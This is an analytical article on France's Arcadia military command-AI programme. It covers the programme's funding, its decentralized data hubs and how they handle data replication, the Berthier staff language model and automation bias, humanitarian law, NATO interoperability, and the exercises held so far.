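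*Doctrine militaire et transformation des conflits*, a report from the Paris School of Economic Warfare (EGE), recommends that France calculate and regularly update a critical-dependence score for Arcadia and other programmes. Calculating the score would at least require someone to list the suppliers. A practical trial would be more convincing. The ministry could give an outside company only the documents that the ministry owns, ask the company to replace one component, and measure how long it takes.

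### The money

France has not given Arcadia a public budget, and the available figures measure different things.

| Amount | Period | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Billions of euros" | Not stated | Arcadia | Figure reported by La Lettre |
| €500 million | 2026–2030 | AI for command | Amendment that deputies rejected |
| €2 billion | 2024–2030 | All defence AI | Existing spending plan, as cited in the amendment |
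| €1.3 billion a year | Annual | All CND purchases | Figure reported by La Lettre |
| €36 billion | 2026–2030 | Extra money for the forces as a whole | Government's proposal to Parliament |

The "billions" are hard to reconcile with the €2 billion for defence AI. That sum also has to pay for AI in intelligence, cybersecurity, maintenance, navigation and imagery, so Arcadia could not take billions from it by 2030. The estimate may cover a period well beyond 2030, or include servers, networks and support that the ministry pays for from other budgets. The CND's purchases alone would come to €6.5 billion over five years at the current rate. The estimate may also be too high, because companies competing for a contract have little reason to play down its size.

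In *Amendement N°731 (Rect)*, the deputy Cormier-Bouligeon (2026) proposed reserving €500 million for command AI over 2026–2030, or about €100 million a year, with priority for software that companies design, develop and operate in France or another EU country. Systematic and Thales would both have qualified for that priority. Starting in 2027, the government would also have had to report to Parliament every year on the spending, the experiments and the deployment of French systems with allied forces.

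He argued that without a reserved sum, command AI would lose out to uses that industry had already developed further. His case rested mostly on dividing up the existing €2 billion and adding to it from the update, rather than on asking for the whole amount as new money. He did not mention Arcadia. He said he had worked on the amendment with the company Helio Advisory, and he praised French start-ups that already sell such software, so the proposal had commercial as well as strategic supporters.

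The ministry can still pay for Arcadia from its general AI, digital and equipment budgets, so the rejection of the amendment does not mean that deputies rejected Arcadia itself. But Parliament lost the annual report, which would have given outsiders an official account of what command AI costs and whether it works.

The update to the military spending plan became law in August 2026. It began as a bill to raise planned spending for 2024–2030 from €400 billion to €436 billion, while the Senate's defence committee wanted €450 billion. The version deputies debated in May lists "command capabilities" among the priorities for high-intensity war, along with drones, air defence and long-range strike, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 06 mai 2026* (2026). The passage gives no sum for them. Vautrin gave the Senate figures for other priorities, including an extra €8.5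 billion for munitions and €2 billion for drones.

Even a specific sum in the plan would not have guaranteed the money, because Parliament votes the funds in each year's budget. Dominique de Legge, who examined the bill for the Senate's finance committee, said that more than a third of the €36 billion would go towards correcting earlier underfunding. He also expected the president elected in 2027 to revise the country's budget plans. The earliest date for Arcadia to enter service is after that election, and France has so far failed to win EU funding for it. The next government could therefore decide how much of Arcadia to buy before any headquarters has formally started using it.

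## How Arcadia stores and moves battlefield data

The French Army is already buying Arcadia's data hubs, whatever the next government decides about the system as a whole. The hubs travel with a command post and store and share battlefield data locally. General Justel said in June that the Army had a network of them.

According to UNDEF, Justel described a "highly decentralized" system in which all command posts connect to these servers in a mesh. The nodes in a mesh connect directly to one another, so the network does not depend on a single centre. He contrasted this with Maven, which he sees as a distant central cloud, though his view of a competing product needs separate checking.

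Justel gave two reasons for spreading the data: the surviving posts can keep working after an attack or a lost connection, and the design is "easier to implement". He did not explain the second reason. He may have meant that the Army can start with the hubs it owns and add others one at a time, whereas a central cloud is little use until every post has a good long-distance link to it. That would make Arcadia easier to install, but software that keeps many servers synchronized is harder to write than software for one site, and technicians have more machines to maintain.

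More evidence supports the first reason. In 2022 Ukrainian forces repeatedly struck Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka, an airfield near Kherson. CDEC (2023), the French Army's doctrine and command-training centre, circulated a digest of an article about the strikes by three American officers. They called the airfield "the graveyard of command posts" and urged Western armies to modernise their command systems quickly. Airbus (2026), one of the companies developing Arcadia, also expects armies to replace large central command posts with dispersed ones that are more likely to survive.

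Justel's description leaves most of the engineering open.

| Question | What Justel said | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Command posts connect to field-deployed servers in a mesh | How many hubs there are, and whether each links to all the others |
| Copies | The design "distributes the data" | Which data, and on how many hubs |
| Failure | What remains of the network stays autonomous | For how long, and with which functions |
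| Conflicting records | Nothing | How posts settle them after a break |
| AI models | Nothing about where they run | Whether a post that loses its links can still use them |

The word "cloud" can be confusing here because an army can also take a cloud into the field. NATO has ordered a deployable one from Thales and Leonardo for its special forces command, according to Theatrum Belli's *L’OTAN confie à Thales et Leonardo un cloud sécurisé déployable* (2026). In Theatrum Belli's *Le combat en réseau data-centré*, Hubert Legrand, a retired general who now handles government relations for a Thales division, describes a network of data hubs as the way to get a "combat cloud". The important questions are how far away the servers are and how many of them the army can lose and still operate.

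### Five command posts, with and without a centre

In a hypothetical network that does not show Arcadia's real layout, five command posts depend on one central cloud, each through a single link. If the cloud fails, all five lose every shared service at once. Officers can still read data saved on their own computers, but they no longer receive one another's sightings.

Now suppose that each of the five posts has its own hub and a direct link to each of the other four. This makes ten links (5 × 4 ÷ 2, because each link joins two posts). If a missile destroys one post, the network loses that headquarters and its four links, but the other four posts keep the six links among them and the shared service.

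The mesh is also harder to break up by cutting links. An enemy has to cut four links to isolate one post, compared with one in the centralised system. Splitting the five posts into groups of two and three takes six cuts.

These numbers overstate the mesh's reliability, because links that use the same radio band tend to fail together. One strong jammer could break several of them at once. Ten links spread over radio, satellite and cable are much safer than ten radio links. The comparison also slightly understates the cloud's reliability, because an operator can run it from several data centres, which leaves the long-distance connection as the main weak point.

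A real force would have many more than five posts. General Pierre Schill, the French Army's chief, told deputies that it aims to be able to deploy a division in 2027 and a corps in 2030 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, du général d’armée Pierre Schill*, 2026). The army tested new command technology and concepts at both levels in the Orion 26 exercise, according to Ebbutt's *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise ‘Orion 26’*. Twenty posts would need 190 links for a full mesh, and 40 would need 780. In practice, most posts would have a few links and pass on messages for their neighbours. The network's resilience would then depend on how many independent routes reach each post. If five posts form a chain, for example, losing the middle one cuts the network in two, even if it is called a mesh.

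### The price of keeping copies

The four surviving posts can use the destroyed post's data only if they already have a copy. The simplest solution is for every post to store everything. If the five posts share 10 terabytes of data, they need 50 terabytes of storage in total, and every update has to reach four other posts.

In a war, radio capacity is scarcer than disk space. The position of an enemy column might take 200 bytes, which a link carrying one megabit per second can send in about two thousandths of a second. Ten minutes of drone film at five megabits per second comes to 375 megabytes. The same link would need 50 minutes to send that to one hub, and would still have to send it to three more.

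A sensible designer would therefore copy positions, orders and stock levels to every hub, but keep each film on only two. Film would then take up twice the storage of a single copy, rather than five times. Losing one hub would destroy no film. Losing two would destroy about a tenth of it if the copies were spread evenly, because five hubs form ten possible pairs. An officer might then see a column on the map but be unable to check the pictures used to place it there.

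### When the network splits

A lost post at least stops producing data. If the network splits, both halves carry on and their records drift apart.

Suppose posts A and B lose contact with C, D and E at 06:14, while an enemy column is driving towards a bridge at 400 metres a minute. At 06:15 A's drone films the column stopping under some trees. C never receives the report, and its software assumes the column is still moving. By 06:24, although every computer is working as designed, A's display shows the column 400 metres past its 06:14 position and C's shows it four kilometres past, a difference of 3.6 kilometres.

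No software can remove this problem completely. The CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, concerns three properties of a system that keeps data on several servers:

- Consistency means that anyone who reads a record gets the latest version, wherever in the system somebody wrote it.
- Availability means that every working server answers every request with a real answer, not an error message.
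- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps operating when messages between its servers are lost.

The theorem shows that no system can guarantee all three. When an officer at C asks where the column is, C's hub can give the old position, which breaks consistency, or refuse to answer until the link returns, which breaks availability. It can't give the new position because that exists only on the other side of the break.

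An army can't guarantee that its network will never split, so the theorem leaves it to choose between consistency and availability, and only while a split lasts. Justel in effect chose availability by saying that the surviving parts should stay autonomous.

When the network splits, letting both sides keep updating the map is usually right for enemy positions. Most commanders would prefer an old position, clearly marked with its age, to no position at all. A common way to protect consistency is to let only the side with a majority of the servers change records. Here, C, D and E could go on updating the map while A and B could only read it, even though A has the drone that can see the column.

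Ammunition is different because a divided network can promise the same missiles twice. If a depot holds 40 anti-tank missiles and each half of the network promises 30 to its own units, the staff have promised 60, and software cannot supply the missing 20 when the links return. One remedy is to give each of the five posts control of eight missiles in advance, so that A and B can promise at most 16 between them and the other three at most 24. This wastes some flexibility, since A and B may run short while C has missiles to spare, but it keeps the posts from promising more than the depot holds. A well-designed command system would therefore use different rules for different kinds of data.

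### Merging the records afterwards

Once the links return, the hubs have to combine what they recorded separately. The easiest rule, keeping the record with the latest timestamp, is risky because it discards the other record and relies on accurate clocks. If C's clock runs five minutes fast, C's guess can overwrite A's more recent observation.

A better method is to count changes. Each hub keeps a tally of how many times every hub has edited a record. Suppose that, before the split, the column's record had three edits from A and two from C. Each hub then edits the record once, so A's version shows four and two, while C's shows three and three. Neither version includes all the edits in the other, so the software can detect that the two hubs worked independently and flag both versions for an analyst to review. If A's version had shown four and three, it would have included C's change and could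 safely have replaced C's version.

The most useful step is to store observations separately from conclusions. "A drone filmed 14 vehicles here at 06:15" stays true whatever another sensor reports later. The hubs can pool all such observations in any order, remove duplicates and recalculate the column's position. Data structures that always merge cleanly in this way are called conflict-free replicated data types. The software must also store each deletion as its own entry. Otherwise, if A's analyst removes a false sighting, C's old copy will bring it back.

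A person still has to resolve some conflicts in the data. If one post marks a group of vehicles as hostile and another marks it as friendly, averaging the labels doesn't help, and choosing the newer one could get people killed.

Merging also has to happen quickly. A perfect merge half an hour after a split would help the staff plan the next day but would be useless to a gun crew. Legrand writes that in Ukraine the cycle from intelligence to fire takes a few minutes at most. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness* that Arcadia will include a planned "kill web", a network for passing targets from many sensors to many weapons.

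### Radio, power and small servers

Local hubs reduce the need for long-distance links, but command posts still have to exchange data with each other. Legrand, whose employer sells military radios, warns that even the best combat platform is useless once an enemy jams it. He recommends using everything from shortwave radio to 5G and satellites, and hiding military traffic among civilian signals. The French government is funding some of this, and Schill told the Assemblée nationale that the updated military spending plan strengthens satellite access, the Army's Contact radios and the mixing of networks inside command posts.

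Every transmission can also help an enemy find the sender. Hubs that constantly copy data to one another transmit a lot, so an army that disperses its headquarters to hide them could reveal them through these updates. A post may have to stay silent for an hour and accept an outdated picture of the battlefield, which for the software is the same as a split.

The AI models are another difficulty because they have to fit on the hubs if a post is to keep using them without a connection. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers learned in training. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 24 billion of them needs 48 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone. Engineers can shrink the model to 12 gigabytes by rounding each parameter to half a byte, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. A model ten times as large would still need 120 gigabytes after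 rounding, which requires a much more expensive server.

The power needs of one small machine are manageable. A hub that draws 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as an electric heater, uses 36 kilowatt-hours a day, which a diesel generator can produce from roughly 12 litres of fuel. A rack that draws 10 kilowatts needs about 80 litres a day, plus cooling. A division can carry that much fuel, but the heat and noise are harder to accept at a post trying to stay hidden. Legrand lists low energy use among the Army's technical goals, and the Army's Future Combat Command is looking at "frugal artificial intelligence" that uses as little energy as possible, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *French Army wants to keep adversaries guessing on see-through battlefield*.

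Updating the models is awkward too, because sending a 12-gigabyte model over the one-megabit link would take almost 27 hours. Driving it there on a disk would be faster, but until the disk arrives, two posts may run different versions and get different results from the same film.

The French Navy has chosen a similar approach. Cols Bleus (2025), its magazine, describes a plan to give combat units onboard data hubs with AI by 2030. In its illustrated scenario, the hubs keep processing data locally when jamming cuts communications. The plan shows that the idea has support outside the Army, but it is weak evidence of whether Arcadia will work, because a frigate already has generators and cooling, which a command post in a wood has to bring with it.

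Arcadia could also combine local and distant computing. Legrand expects dispersed, mobile command posts to keep a link to specialists and systems in mainland France. A large model there could handle the demanding work while the connection lasts, and a small one on the hub could take over when it fails. French officers have not said that Arcadia works this way, but it would be an obvious compromise. Staff would have to get used to an assistant that becomes less capable when the connection fails, which may be when they need it most.

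### If the enemy captures a hub

A missile that destroys a hub removes one copy of the data, but soldiers who capture a hub intact may be able to read what it stores. If every hub holds all the data, one overrun post could expose the plans of all five. A data centre in France faces other threats, but not capture by a reconnaissance patrol.

Encryption is the main defence. The disks are unreadable without a key, which the staff can keep on a removable device and destroy as they leave. Encryption works less well if the attackers arrive while the hub is running and an officer is still logged in. Access rules attached to the data can limit what that officer's account can open. The Army can also store less on the most exposed hubs, but then the other posts have fewer copies to fall back on.

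The other posts also need to stop trusting the captured machine, or the enemy could use it to send them false sightings. Somebody has to issue that order and get it to every hub. Legrand suggests that the corps headquarters should manage data for the whole network, which would give one post the job even if many posts store the data. If the enemy captures that post, another needs the authority to take over. If the network has split, A and B may keep accepting reports from C's hub for hours after C has fallen.

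## What the AI does for staff officers and what stays with commanders

The AI that reads a hub's data can mislead a headquarters even when the data is accurate and no enemy has tampered with the system. The French Army guards against this by having officers make the decisions. How well this works depends on what the software gives them and how long they have to review it.

### What the Army has disclosed about Berthier

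Berthier, the Army's language model for staff officers, summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps draft courses of action, the options from which a commander chooses, according to UNDEF. Justel said that decisions remain with commanders.

The Army developed Berthier itself, according to the same report. It may have trained a model from scratch or, far more cheaply, trained an existing one further on military documents. It does not appear to have named a base model, described the training data or published an evaluation. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that France has favoured Mistral's models over foreign ones for defence, so a Mistral model is the obvious candidate for the base, but this is a guess. Berthier is separate from GenIAl.intradef, the general office assistant that the Ministère des Armées announced in February 2025.

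A public experiment shows how developers could make such a model. For a 2025 research challenge, AMIAD supplied about 9,000 documents on defence, and a team from the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France used them to adapt a small Mistral model with seven billion parameters. According to *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025), the team first trained the model on more military text, then on questions with reference answers.

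The documents came from the ministry's website, its internal files and Wikipedia. Most of the 2,864 internal files were orders and circulars from the official bulletin, and 237 contained doctrine or lessons learned. The team used GPT-4.1-mini, a model from the American company OpenAI, to turn AMIAD's documents into about 90,000 exercises, such as writing a summary or answering a factual question. Some exercises were flawed, including a question about the meaning of "the message" connected with General Leclerc's plane, which nobody could answer without the original text.

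The adapted models had more defence knowledge than the original, performed better on defence tasks and kept their general abilities. However, pages from the same document could appear in both the training and test data, so the test may have been easier than real staff work.

At about 14 gigabytes, a model of this size would fit on a modest data hub. OpenAI's part in the training shows that a French model can be developed with help from American software. The Army has not said whether Berthier was.

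### Useful answers and harmful ones

The examples below are hypothetical.

| Use | Good output | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | "East lane cleared of mines at 04:10, west lane not checked", with a link to the engineers' report | "Road cleared of mines" |
| Retrieving data | "18 anti-tank missiles at 05:40", with the unit and the source | "40 anti-tank missiles", from yesterday's report |
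| Drafting options | Three different plans, each with its assumptions and figures | A plan that sends a company over a bridge at 07:15, when engineers will blow it up at 07:00 |

The error in the summary is the hardest to notice, because the sentence reads well and nothing on the screen shows that a lane is missing. An officer can catch it only by opening the engineers' report, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A reasonable compromise is to link every sentence to its source and require officers to open the source when lives depend on the sentence.

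A search program usually finds the documents, and the language model writes an answer from them. The search can fetch an old report, or the model can attribute one unit's missiles to another. Abbreviations make this worse, and Rousseau and colleagues had to allow for acronyms with several meanings when they processed the ministry's lists. At a post that has lost its links, yesterday's figure may be the newest one on the hub, so an answer that omits the figure's time is dangerous even if the model copied the figure correctly.

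The faulty plan combines two facts that may both be correct in their own documents, and it can read well even though nobody has checked it against the engineers' timetable. Other kinds of AI are better suited to that check. Thales describes genetic programming, in which software generates many candidate solutions, scores them, then combines and alters them over successive rounds. Thales considers hybrids of different AI methods the most effective. In a hybrid, one program could test routes and timings before the language model writes up the plan. The Army has not said whether Berthier works with such a program.

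### Image recognition

The Ministère des Armées' *L'IA enjeux de défense* describes DEMAIA, an AMIAD program that detects military vehicles through the sights of the Army's Scorpion armoured vehicles, which is a different task from assisting staff officers.

Testers can easily score a detector. If they show it 100 vehicles and it finds 90 but also marks ten objects that are not vehicles, it has missed a tenth of the vehicles, and a tenth of its detections are false. A summary is harder to score because two good officers would summarise the same report differently.

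Mistakes can also pass from one program to the other. A detector might label an object a tank with 60% confidence, and a language model might then write "one tank at the crossroads". The reader would not see the 60% and would mistake a guess for an observation.

French officers have not said clearly which of these programs Arcadia includes. Justel presented Berthier as part of the Army's wider work on AI for command, but did not say it was part of Arcadia. Safran.AI's involvement and the comparison with Project Maven in Ruitenberg's April article both suggest that Arcadia includes image recognition.

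### What studies of AI-assisted planning measure

American trials offer some evidence on AI in planning. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) describes the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints, which simulated people and machines working together in wargames and cut evaluation from several hours to a few minutes. At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, AI made wargaming faster, let planners explore many more options and their effects, and strengthened their understanding of doctrine.

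These gains in speed and in the number of options do not show that the resulting plans were better. A staff that gets 12 options instead of three in the same hour has five minutes for each instead of 20. In staff college wargames, instructors can also correct a bad plan before anyone acts on it.

In a King's College London experiment from February 2026, language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises and made the decisions themselves, which is far from Berthier's reported role. The experiment is relevant to what might happen if commanders handed over their decisions, but it is little help in judging whether a model can summarise an engineers' report.

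### The French position

At AMIAD's launch, Admiral Vandier, then the second-ranking officer in the French armed forces, said that AI should do some of what analysts and officers in the field already do, and do it better, but that the aim was not to replace them. It should also do what they cannot manage when there is "not enough time to think", according to Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*. This is a good reason to want the software, but officers under that much time pressure cannot check its output.

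According to EGE's student report *IA embarquée et autonomie décisionnelle*, France also rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons and keeps effective human control wherever the task is critical enough to need it. The second commitment matters more for Arcadia, which is not a weapon. An order to fire is plainly critical. A summary of road conditions can be critical too, even though it looks like office work, because the missing lane in the example could kill a crew.

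The Army has been discussing the problem for years. The Armée de Terre's *Programme Journée d'études IA & Commandement* (2023), for a study day at the Saint-Cyr military academy, includes the questions of how a commander under pressure could avoid choosing by default and how officers could avoid becoming mere operators.

### Two minutes to choose

Suppose a major on night duty receives three AI-drafted options for stopping an enemy column. In two minutes the column will leave the open road, where artillery can hit it most easily. Each option is 300 words long, so reading all three at 240 words a minute would take three minutes and 45 seconds. He spends 75 seconds reading the first, a recommendation to fire at a crossroads with a note that there are no civilians nearby. He then glances at the map and approves it.

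The statement about civilians came from a report filed the previous evening. At 05:50 that morning, a village mayor began evacuating people by bus along the same road. The mayor's message reached headquarters, but the draft left it out.

Formally, a French officer made the decision. He had the authority to refuse, and his approval will be in the log. But he did not compare the options or know the one fact that would have changed his mind. For his approval to be a real judgement, he needed to see what the recommendation was based on, have time to check the riskiest part, and be able to say no without having to explain more afterwards than if he had said yes.

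Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid suggests and stop looking for evidence against it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it with a simulated flight task and an aid that was usually but not always right. People who had the aid missed events it did not flag. Some also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The major makes the first mistake when he misses the buses. He would have made the second if he had approved the strike with the mayor's message open on the next screen.

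Better software may not reduce the number of serious errors that officers miss. Suppose a staff receives 100 drafts a day, five contain a serious error, and officers catch half of these. On average, 2.5 bad drafts get through. If an improved model produces only three bad drafts, but officers have come to trust it and catch only one in ten, 2.7 get through. These figures are invented, but they show why the Army would need to test the officers and the software together.

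The order of the options also matters, since a rushed reader may see only the first. The software could shuffle them, but a major with two minutes would probably get more help from one line: "Civilians: last report used 21:40 yesterday; newer message not included." The major could read that in a few seconds and would know what to check.

The usual example of a person resisting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant-colonel. Krim (2026), in *Terminator sous LSD*, retells how a satellite warning system reported one American missile launch on 26 September 1983, and then four more. Procedure required Petrov to pass the alert to his superiors, who would have had minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He did not, and later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles.

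Petrov had an idea of what an attack should look like, independent of the warning system. The major may have no such idea if one system supplies his map, summary and options, unless he has followed the sector himself all night. Petrov is also famous because he was right, so his case is weak evidence of how most officers would behave.

In an interview, *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA* (Legros, 2026), the philosopher Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre argues that human control has to be more than a last-minute veto. The major's approval fails that test, although it satisfies the rule that a commander decides. *Le droit international humanitaire à l'épreuve de l'utilisation de l'IA militaire* (Malbec, 2026), a prize-winning thesis, devotes a chapter to how human control erodes when people supervise AI targeting.

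### AMIAD and the law of war

International humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. These duties apply to the major's strike regardless of who or what wrote the plan. The EU's AI Act would not help him, because it excludes military uses. A machine cannot be criminally liable, so EGE's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif* examines the possible responsibility of the state, the soldier, the manufacturer and whoever certified the system. The major is the easiest of these to identify, because his name is in the log.

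Supporters of military AI argue that it could spare civilians by making targeting more precise and reducing human error. Critics reply that its decisions may be as bad as people's or worse (Harper, *L'IA va-t-elle transformer la manière dont les conflits armés sont déclenchés*, 2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross leans towards the critics. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026), which covers decision-support software as well as weapons, it warns that new military technologies often increase the risks to civilians.

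AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told deputies in January 2025 that his agency does not write the ministry's AI ethics. AMIAD works with the ministry's ethics committee, and its engineers develop tools closely with the forces that will use them. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025) also records him saying that nobody in the ministry would agree to use a tool that commanders had not mastered. He may well be right, but people affected by automation bias usually believe they are in control. The issue was still under discussion in October 2026, when Thierry interviewed the agency's technical deputy director about reconciling AI in operations with humanitarian law.

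At the same hearing, Rondepierre divided military AI into office tools, tools for "considered time" and AI embedded in real-time systems such as missiles. Berthier seems to belong in the second group, which covers the conduct of operations and logistics. But the major uses it with two minutes to spare, which leaves him little time to consider a draft. Testers would learn little about his situation if they gave officers an hour with each one.

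Rondepierre described testing autonomous air combat software in a simulator before deciding how to fly it. The Army could run a similar test in a staff exercise, planting 20 serious errors among 200 AI drafts and counting how many the officers catch with two minutes per draft and with ten. A second group could do the same work without AI. If the officers with two minutes caught only eight of the 20, the Army would know it had to give them more time or shorter drafts.

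## Trials so far and compatibility with NATO systems

The French Army does not appear to have published a test of that kind, or results from any other trial of Arcadia. At his briefing in June 2026, General Justel said the Army had already used Arcadia in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, and would take it to CWIX, NATO's interoperability exercise in Poland, later that month. A fair amount of information about these exercises is public, but almost none of it covers how Arcadia performed.

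### What "interoperable" can mean

Two armies' systems can work together to very different degrees. In the simplest case, they exchange files, which almost any two systems can do. For example, a French headquarters might send a German one a document with the position of an enemy column, and a German officer would type the coordinates into her software. If that takes two minutes and the column is moving at 400 metres a minute, its position on her map will be 800 metres off by the time she finishes.

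Sharing a live picture is harder. The French system sends the track itself, and the German display moves it with each update. The two programs need a shared identifier for the column as well as a common data format. If updates arrive every 30 seconds and the German software treats each one as a new sighting, the map will show 20 columns after ten minutes.

In the closest form of cooperation, forces use one another's services. The German officer might search a French server for the original drone footage, or use a French program to calculate when the column will reach the bridge. The French system then has to recognise a foreign officer's account, check what she is allowed to see and return the results in a format her software can use.

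A supplier can truthfully call its product interoperable in any of these cases. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which leads CWIX, sets a stricter test. It counts sending data as true interoperability only if the receiving side can "understand, trust and act upon" the information.

### Federated Mission Networking

Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is NATO's framework for connecting its members' command systems through a common standard, so that each country adapts its system only once. Linking every pair of the 32 members' systems separately would take 496 links (32 × 31 ÷ 2). FMN grew out of the network the allies built in Afghanistan, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking*.

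FMN is a set of standards, procedures and management bodies that countries use to set up a network for one operation or exercise and close it down afterwards. Some participants bring a complete network with all the essential services, others bring only part of one, and "hosted users" bring none and work on somebody else's. France wants to lead a multinational corps, so it presumably needs Arcadia to be part of a complete French network. As a hosted user, a French headquarters would depend on another country's servers, which the project is meant to avoid.

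NATO publishes the technical requirements in numbered versions called spirals. For certification, a country builds its system to a particular spiral, tests each function against other countries' systems, and fixes and retests whatever fails. It can then declare a force compliant based on the results. At CWIX 2026, NRDC-GR, a Greek-led NATO corps headquarters, had 15 staff officers and specialists checking its systems against Spiral 5. Because the requirements change from one spiral to the next, "FMN compliant" means little without a spiral number. Neither Justel nor Palantir gave one in the remarks that Defense News reported.

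A corps that fights under NATO must meet the agreed FMN specifications. NATO's digital strategy (2026) requires the national systems of forces assigned to its supreme commander in Europe to meet them on the agreed timetable. According to NATO's procurement document *MS 424309 FMN SPIRAL 45s* (2025), falling short would reduce the ability to command the forces assigned to an operation. That document concerns NATO's own deployable equipment, which also has to keep up with the FMN spirals.

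The digital strategy also gives France a commercial reason to meet the interoperability standards. Under it, NATO bodies should adopt a solution that NATO or a member already owns before buying one, and develop a new one only as a last resort. A solution that allied forces already use can qualify for adoption if it meets the standards. Arcadia might eventually benefit from this rule, but so might Maven, because NATO already owns a version of it.

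### One message, two readers

Allies do not want to share everything, even on a common network. Traditionally, they build a separate network for each group of countries and let everyone on it read all the data it carries. Data-centric security also protects each piece of data with labels and access rules.

Suppose a French analyst writes a message reporting, from intercepted radio traffic, that 14 vehicles halted under trees west of the bridge at 06:15. She labels it secret and releasable only to France and Germany. Her software encrypts the message and binds the label to it so that any change to the label can be detected. The network then copies the message to every command post in the corps, including an Italian one.

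When a German officer clicks on the message, a server compares the nationality and secret clearance on his account with the label and sends him the key. An Italian officer with the same clearance also clicks on it, but Italy is not on the label, so she gets no key and the copy on her own server stays unreadable.

But the Italian officer's battalion may be the one driving towards the trees, so the analyst needs to issue another version that every ally may open, with the position and time but not the source. Software could do this automatically if it stored the position and the source in separately labelled fields. She would then see the column on her map without learning that France can intercept those radios.

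The system depends on people choosing sensible labels and on every country's software interpreting them in the same way. An analyst who marks everything "France only" will prevent leaks, but an Italian crew could die because it never received information it needed. A program that cannot interpret a label has to block the message or ignore the restriction. NATO's STANAG 4774 standard sets out how to write a confidentiality label, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to bind it to the data. The digital strategy also calls for common rules on identity, so that a French server can accept Germany's verification of a German officer.

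Language models make access restrictions harder to enforce. If a model summarises 20 messages, the summary should carry the strictest restrictions among them, or it may reveal the contents of a restricted message to someone who could not open the original. But a single "France only" message would then keep the whole summary from the allies. French officers have not explained how Arcadia handles this.

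### The exercises

| Exercise | Dates | Place | Participants | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dacian Fall 2025 | 20 October–13 November 2025 | Romania and Bulgaria | More than 5,000 troops from ten allies | Expand two NATO battle groups to brigades |
| Orion 26 | October 2025–April 2026 | France | A corps headquarters with five divisional staffs, then 12,500 French troops | Prepare to lead a large war |
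| CWIX 2026 | 8–26 June 2026 | Bydgoszcz, Poland | More than 4,000 people, over 600 systems | Test whether systems work together |

Justel did not give a year for Dacian Fall, but the 2025 edition fits his account. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence lists 1,200 pieces of equipment and ten training areas, nine of them in Romania. A NATO divisional headquarters in Bucharest planned the exercise. The État-major des armées, the French joint staff, lists missile and artillery fire, armoured combat and obstacle crossing among the activities, along with a brigade command post. Arcadia was most likely used at the command post, although the Army has not said where it used the system or which version it had.

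An exercise like this is a good test of whether soldiers can set up the equipment in a field, keep it powered and use it when short of sleep. It is much less informative about a corps, which has far more units and data. The organisers were trying to turn battle groups into brigades, not to evaluate software, so they may have no systematic measurements of Arcadia to publish.

Orion 26 was closer to the job France wants the system to do. In its scenario, hostile forces invaded a NATO country, and the allies defended it and then counter-attacked. In April General Desmeulles commanded about 120,000 notional troops from a camp near Poitiers, with French, Polish, British, Italian and Spanish divisional headquarters under him. According to Defense News' *France puts mobile corps command to the test in major war scenario* (2026), software from the French company Masa Group simulated the combat, and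 the general said this was the first time anyone had taken NATO's command networks into the field.

Desmeulles's remarks are hard to reconcile with Justel's claim that the Army tested Arcadia there. On 11 April, well into the exercise, he said that France would add its own AI-enabled equivalent of Maven "in coming months", so he evidently did not think that his corps already had the finished capability. The Army may have tried an early version or a few components, perhaps with the 1st Division, whose command methods were also being tested, according to Ebbutt. It may also have used Arcadia in the live phase later that month.

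The layout of his headquarters suggests the same. The forward post had about 50 people and six armoured vehicles, and a second post farther back handled logistics. About 90% of the command staff and the main data infrastructure stayed in the citadel at Lille, connected by satellite, radio and mobile networks. This is a sensible way to keep the forward post small, but it resembles the distant centre Justel criticises in Maven more than the network of field servers he promises for Arcadia. Orion 26 therefore cannot have shown that the corps could operate without its main data site unless someone cut off Lille to test this, and no French officer has described such a test.

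During the exercise, three lieutenants playing the enemy found the forward command post fairly easily on 9 April, first from its radio emissions and then with a small drone. Two days later they lost time chasing a decoy. The Army let reporters hear about this weakness in the command post, but it has released nothing as specific about Arcadia.

Simulated combat is also easier for a command system to handle than real combat, because the simulator usually supplies reports with accurate times and in a known format, which real sensors often do not. The exercise can still test whether the displays and procedures cope with a large volume of events, since a simulator can present a corps staff with thousands of them without moving thousands of vehicles.

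### CWIX, the trial with allies

CWIX was the first trial that Justel presented as a test with allies. Troops from other countries had taken part in Dacian Fall and Orion 26, but he did not say their systems had connected to Arcadia.

The Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026) describes an exercise in which engineers connect national and NATO systems, find out what fails, fix it and try again. In 2026 they ran more than 30,000 tests on over 600 systems and other capabilities. If every test paired two of them, each took part in about 100 tests on average. That many tests would be enough to show which allies' systems could read Arcadia's tracks, whether they handled its data as labelled and what broke after a software update.

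France has not published anything of the sort. Accounts of the exercise from the training centre and NATO Allied Command Transformation give totals and do not mention Arcadia. With so many systems present, outsiders cannot infer from the omission whether Arcadia did well. Allied Command Transformation says only that some capabilities performed exactly as intended and that others revealed integration problems. Thales had HexaForce at the same exercise, but a good result for HexaForce would not show that Arcadia did well.

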